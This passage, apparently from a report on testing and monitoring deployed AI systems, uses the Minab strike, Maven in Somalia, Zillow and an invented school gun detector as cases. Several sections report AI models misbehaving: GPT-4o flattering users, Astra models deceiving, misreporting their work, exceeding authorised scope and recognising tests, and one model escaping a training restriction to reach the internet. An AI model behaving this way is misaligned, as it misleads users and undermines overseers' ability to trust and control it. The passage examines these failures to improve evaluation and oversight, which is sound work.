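- The Pentagon keeps a list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. A former official told AP that staff knew the list was out of date, and that job cuts had stopped the work of updating it.

Successive reviews are most effective when reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of noticing a wrong record. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if the files show no sign of the error for 80% of wrong records, every reviewer will miss those. Even if the five review the rest as well as before, they will catch only 0.2 × 97%, or about 19%, of all wrong records. A hundred reviewers working from the same files would catch at most 20%. A single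 reviewer who looked at a recent satellite image or searched for the school online could catch more.

#### The dispute over AI's part

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts. They considered the base a "deliberate target", meaning one that people select in advance and keep on a list for years, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare old and new satellite images and search public information. This is a judgement about what software could have done, since nobody is known to have run such a check on the Minab site before the strike.

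Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for AI. They said staff had entered the site into Maven with its incorrect label, and that it had become one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. Some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract specifies. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. This suggests that such a check was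 feasible, but doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Semafor's sources explain how the wrong label got into the database and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. None of the reports establishes that software chose the school on its own. They also leave unclear how the warnings that commanders bypassed relate to those that some staff expected from Maven. If most records on Iran were old, staff may have seen so many warnings that they stopped paying attention, but no published account confirms this.

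All of this comes from anonymous officials, and Palantir has a stake in the answer. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon planned in October to withhold its report until after the elections at the earliest.

#### Why an image test would have missed the error

If testers of an image-recognition model take their labels from the target database, they will count "military facility" as the correct answer for the Minab site and mark a model wrong for recognising the playground. With correct labels, they can measure how well the model interprets images, but not whether anyone will give it a recent image or whether its answer will reach the database. Maven's accuracy at recognising military equipment, whatever it is now, is therefore a poor guide to the risk of such a strike.

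To measure that risk, testers would have to plant errors in the records. They could take 200 sites whose use they know, give 20 of them an outdated entry, send all 200 through the whole process at wartime speed, and count the outdated entries that reach final approval. Even if the staff caught all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the revolvers.

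Each alert at the invented school names a camera, and the school's records link that camera to a corridor. If an electrician moved camera 14 to another wing last summer and nobody updated the records, the police would go to the wrong end of the building even if the model were perfect.

### From a silent trial to a randomised comparison

Raman and colleagues propose "staged evaluation", in which developers check their assumptions from cheapest to most expensive. They first list the differences between the benchmark and the place of use. Then they collect a small sample of real inputs, measure how far the model's performance falls on them, and make repairs. After that, they rank their assumptions about people's behaviour and test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. Raman and colleagues have not shown that this leads to safer products, but it avoids spending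 money on a large trial of a system that cannot read the photographs.

#### Run it silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while nobody acts on its output. Such a trial in Thailand could have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads before any patient made an unnecessary trip.

The invented school would send the alarms to a log for a few weeks while its staff worked as usual. For every image, the log should record whether the system gave an answer, how long it took and which location it named. Someone who has not seen the log should write down what the staff noticed unaided, because the software has to do better than that. The school must also decide beforehand what to do if a real gun appears. It could have one trained person check the highest-scoring alarms at once, although the trial would then no longer be completely silent.

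Because the staff never see the alarms, a silent trial cannot show whether they would trust them too much or ignore them.

#### Let a few people use it under supervision

The school next turns the alerts on at one entrance, and a second person checks every decision before anyone calls the police. During this trial, testers can measure automation bias. Suppose they plant 30 false alarms over a month, all on pictures of harmless objects, and the clerk accepts six, or 20%. Some of the pictures may fool anyone, so the testers also show all 30 without an alarm to clerks who haven't seen them. If those clerks mistake only one for a gun, or about 3%, the alarm accounts for most of the first clerk's mistakes.

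The testers should also plant guns that the software does not flag, and put a few errors in the camera list. They should repeat the test at the busiest hour, since a clerk who checks carefully when there are three alerts a day may not do so when there are fifty. An official who must approve a thousand targets may also check less carefully. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

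#### Compare users with non-users at random

The last step is to find out whether people do better with the system than without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define an AI system's utility for a person pursuing a particular goal as a difference:

utility = what the person can do after using the system − what the person could do before

They reached this view after examining 28 cases in education, healthcare, software and law in which good test scores did not lead to useful results. Because they were looking for such failures, the cases don't show how common the problem is.

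A plain comparison of before and after can mislead, because staff gain experience and circumstances change. A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two success rates near p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent cases:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

With Bean's 600 responses per group and a success rate of 43%, d is about 8 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, whether the models improved or worsened people's choice of action.

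Trials should usually randomize whole clinics or schools, because colleagues who share an office learn from each other. This requires a larger trial, because patients at the same clinic tend to be similar, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent cases.

Shootings are too rare for any school to use as the outcome measure. Several schools could instead hold drills with replica guns, half of them with the software, and measure how soon staff reach the right corridor. A faster response in a drill is only a stand-in for safety, just as the health workers' good opinion of their notes was a stand-in for better testing. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want developers to test people without the system after they have used it for a while. The schools could switch the software off for one more drill and see whether staff still watch the screens.

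An army cannot randomly choose which real strikes are planned with the software, but it can randomly assign teams in an exercise. Half the teams would use the software and half would work without it. All would have the same deadline, and the same outdated records would be hidden among their targets. The organisers would then count how many schools each team approved as targets.

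## Watching the system after release and deciding when to stop

A trial ends after a few weeks or months, but the invented school may run its software for ten years. In that time, someone will replace the cameras, the company will update the model, and pupils will learn where the cameras don't reach. The school therefore has to keep measuring the software's performance, and the errors that matter most to the school take the longest to discover.

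### What the school can see, and how soon

| What to watch (invented example) | When the school knows | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and blur of the images, cameras that are offline | At once | Whether the model's answers are still right |
| Number of alarms | Within days | Whether the model has changed or the building has |
| False alarms | The same day, when a clerk looks at them | How many guns the model misses |
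| Missed guns | After someone finds the gun or gets hurt, or never | How many others went unnoticed |

This difference in timing can push a school towards a bad threshold. The front office deals with about 56 false alarms a day and wants fewer. If the school raises the threshold, false alarms fall the next morning, but the extra misses may go unnoticed for years. A manager who judges the threshold by complaints alone will keep raising it.

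Changes in the images are the earliest warning. Banks often measure such changes with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category before and after:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When the school bought the software, 55% of its images came from well-lit places, 40% from dim corridors and 5% from cameras looking straight down. Suppose the caretaker fits weaker bulbs, and the shares become 35%, 60% and 5%. The index is then 0.09 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth checking and one above 0.25 is serious.

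The rule of thumb ignores how well the model performs in each category. The school knows that the model found 98% of guns in good light and 68% in dim corridors, so it can estimate the drop in recall directly, without waiting for someone to bring in a gun. Expected recall falls from 81–86% to 75–80%.

A sudden drop in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise. If a camera update darkens every picture, the model may stop mistaking umbrellas for guns, and false alarms may fall from 56 a day to 20. But the darker pictures may also make it miss real guns.

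Checking a random sample of the images that raised no alarm would not help much. Only about one image in two million contains a gun that the model missed, so a guard could check 10,000 such images every week for years and find nothing. Staff can instead repeat the test with replica guns every month. Suppose they do 20 independent walks past the cameras and treat four or more misses as a warning. If recall is still 95%, they will get a false warning 1.6% of the time. If recall has dropped to 70%, they have an 89% chance of noticing in the first month.

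### When a system changes its own data

Developers often retrain a model on records from its own deployment, which the model may have influenced. This creates a feedback loop in which retraining reinforces the model's errors.

Suppose the invented company gathers a year of images from all its customers, and 1,000 of them show a gun held low against a leg. The old model flagged 690, and guards confirmed them. Nobody looked at the other 310, so the company's records list them as harmless. If a new model trained on these records can't tell the two groups apart, it will give each image a score of about 0.69, because 69% of them are labeled as guns. The alarm threshold is 0.80, so the new model will miss all 1,000. A test set from the same records would count 310 of those misses as correct. The next year's records would then contain no confirmed guns held low.

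The new model might instead learn to tell the two groups apart, and would then just repeat the old model's mistakes. Either way, the company needs labels from people who didn't rely on the alarms.

People's responses to a model's warnings can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a hospital's software warns of sepsis in 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop it without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show sepsis in 20 of the 100, so precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will learn to underestimate the risk for patients like those whose sepsis was prevented.

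### Zillow Offers

Sometimes people decide which of a model's errors take effect. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold homes. Its offers depended on software that forecast each home's resale price.

An invented example shows why a good average forecast was not enough. A company makes offers on 1,000 homes, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero.

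| Offers (invented) | Number | Sellers who accept | Total effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too high | 500 | 300 | $6 million overpaid |
| $20,000 too low | 500 | 100 | $2 million underpaid |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | $4 million overpaid |

The company overpays by an average of $10,000 on the homes it buys, although a held-out test on all 1,000 homes would show no bias. Economists call this adverse selection. Sellers also know about problems such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, so they are better than chance at spotting an offer that is too high.

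Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its letter to shareholders that day reported a $304 million write-down on its homes for the third quarter, and Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth. The segment that bought and sold homes lost $881 million in 2021.

Zillow also had to wait to find out how accurate its forecasts were. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so for most of its recent purchases it could not yet compare the forecast with a sale price.

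Accounts of why Zillow lost money differ. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which had risen very fast before the rise slowed. But Opendoor, a larger rival in the same market, reported no comparable write-down that quarter, though it lost heavily a year later, when prices fell. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers to catch up with Opendoor, which would make the losses partly the result of a management decision. A shortage of builders also left Zillow with a backlog of homes awaiting repairs, which gave prices more time to change before the homes could be sold.

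Adverse selection is compatible with all of these explanations, because a seller is more likely to accept an offer that is too high, whatever caused the error. There is no public data from which to work out how much of the losses it caused. A buyer of such software can still check for it by reporting the error on completed purchases separately from the error on all homes.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

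In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains the model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

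| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | It measured what pleased people, through thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some felt that it was "slightly" off | They worried more about tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit part of their task |

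In the second row, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training makes the model more flattering, and the more flattering model then scores better in the A/B test. Testing with more users would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this bias.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company chose to trust good numbers over the experts' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

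OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure affected a very large number of them.

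*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Feedback buttons miss cases where a person likes an answer at first but regrets following it a month later.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to experts' hands-on checks, and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. This is the company's own account of its mistake, and it doesn't show how well OpenAI has kept these promises.

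### A model that OpenAI did not release

Seventeen months later, tests before release did find a fault. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for long tasks with little human help, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

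The new model was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A score based only on completed tasks would have favoured the release.

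A breach of scope is also easier for a tester to see than flattery. The tester can find a breach by comparing a log of the model's actions with the permission it had. Flattery is a matter of degree, and a single flattering answer may just look friendly. The Astra case therefore shows that OpenAI could find a fault it was looking for and was willing to delay a product because of it. An outsider who doesn't know the failure rates or the cut-off cannot tell how close the decision was.

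OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the model performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards, and monitoring in real use matters more.

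Monitoring also needs someone to act quickly on its alerts. In a separate incident on 20 September, another OpenAI model got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

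### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Companies can read their own logs, but in war, outsiders often have to judge a system by its apparent effects, without knowing when anyone used it. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tried to do this for Project Maven. The US military brought Maven to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book. Its first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

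Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

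Civilian deaths rose by a factor of 3.2. The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. Most of the increase in deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes. Maven may have contributed to the rise in strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in four.

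Other things changed as well. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. That was nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that modest conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise.

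The counts are open to dispute. The US Africa Command (AFRICOM) reported 47 strikes for 2018 in The Washington Times (2019), and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) gives 63 for 2019. These add up to 110, while Airwars lists 153 for nearly the same two years. Airwars includes alleged strikes that AFRICOM has not confirmed, so its list may contain attacks by other forces, or AFRICOM may have left out some of its own strikes.

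Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the figures. AFRICOM had earlier issued flat denials, claiming in March 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

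The day after a strike on 1 April 2018, AFRICOM announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). About a year later, AFRICOM admitted that the strike had killed a woman and a child. Anyone scoring the targeting process before then would have counted the strike as a success.

Other outcomes may never be settled. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025. In October 2026, UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reported the result of a review of strikes eleven months earlier. Residents had described 10 to 12 civilian deaths after the strikes. AFRICOM confirmed the strikes but said the evidence did not meet its standard for accepting responsibility.

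A detection log would not show who was inside a vehicle, as a case from Syria illustrates. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's task was to find vehicles, so a test of vehicle detection would count this as a true positive even if the men were farm workers.

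### Staged release and rules for stopping

A developer who controls the release can avoid the weakness of the Somalia comparison by first giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one.

Suppose the invented company serves 5,000 schools, each with about 28,000 images a week, and a new version of its model has a fault that causes a false alarm on one harmless image in a million. If the company updates 50 schools and waits two weeks, the new version will process 2.8 million images, with a 94% chance that the fault appears at least once. If the company updates every school on the same morning, it can expect about 28 of these false alarms on the first day.

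Releasing a system in stages limits the harm only if someone measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small first stage, and the model passed it. A stage can restrict which users get the system as well as how many. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the original GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that those businesses could fix weaknesses in their computer security.

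The school and the company should decide before each stage what would make them stop. Once a product is running, people have spent money on it and have reasons to explain away a bad result. Writing the rule down also lets them agree in advance how much weight to give an expert's unease when the score is good.

| Signal (invented) | Action agreed before release |
|---|---|
| The model misses 4 or more of 20 replicas in the monthly test | Switch the alerts off and put staff back on the screens |
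| False alarms exceed the daily limit | Look for the cause within one day |
| Police respond to a false alarm with guns drawn | Stop automatic calls to the police until the school has reviewed the case |
| The company updates the model, or the school changes its cameras | Return to a silent trial |

A school that checks its alarm count against a daily limit 180 times a year will see some unusual days by chance. If normal days exceed the limit 5% of the time, the school can expect nine needless investigations a year. It could instead use a higher limit, the average plus three standard deviations. If false alarms averaged 56 a day and arrived independently, the standard deviation would be √56, or about 7.5, and the limit would be 78. But alarms often come in bursts, so the real variation is larger. If the standard deviation in the silent trial was 20, the limit should be 116.

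Stopping has a downside too. In the previous section's example, staff who watched the screens without software noticed 75% of guns, so the school loses some protection whenever it switches off a working model. The stopping rule should therefore include a fallback that someone has tested. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o within a day, but Zillow had no such option for the thousands of homes it had already bought.

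Someone must also have the authority to stop the system without first persuading others. If only the head teacher can switch off the alerts, nobody can follow the rule when the head teacher is away. The same document should state the conditions for restarting, or people will decide them under pressure to resume.

### Turning incidents into tests

Each incident shows the developers a case that their tests did not cover. The invented company should record the image, the model's version, the score and what people did next. It should also log near misses, such as an alert that staff cancelled just before someone called the police.

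If the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, the developers should photograph many packets in different hands and light. If they add only the original image to the test set, the company may correct the error on that one picture and leave the underlying fault. They can train on some of the new pictures but must keep others, unrelated to those, for testing. Every later version has to pass the new test, since an update can bring back an old fault or create a new one, as a routine release did with Waymo's cars around school buses.

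A report also has to reach someone who can correct the error. At Minab, an analyst's note that the site had changed never reached the target database. The school can test whether its own reports get through by reporting a harmless error, such as a camera listed under the wrong corridor, and checking a week later whether anyone has corrected the record.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to track and report serious incidents. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

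In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Reporting depends on someone connecting the harm to the device, which may not happen when software fails to flag a patient with sepsis. The FDA can also approve a plan for changing a model in advance, including how the manufacturer will test each update.

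US road-safety rules have a similar gap. An order that NHTSA revised in June 2025 requires companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving cars within five days. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. But the order covers crashes, so a company does not have to file a crash report when its car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

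The hypothetical school is American, and its gun detector is neither a medical device nor a car, so none of these rules covers it. The school can write similar duties into its contract, though. The company would have to announce every update in advance and tell the school whenever its software misses a gun at another customer's site. The school has no other way to learn of such a miss before having one of its own.
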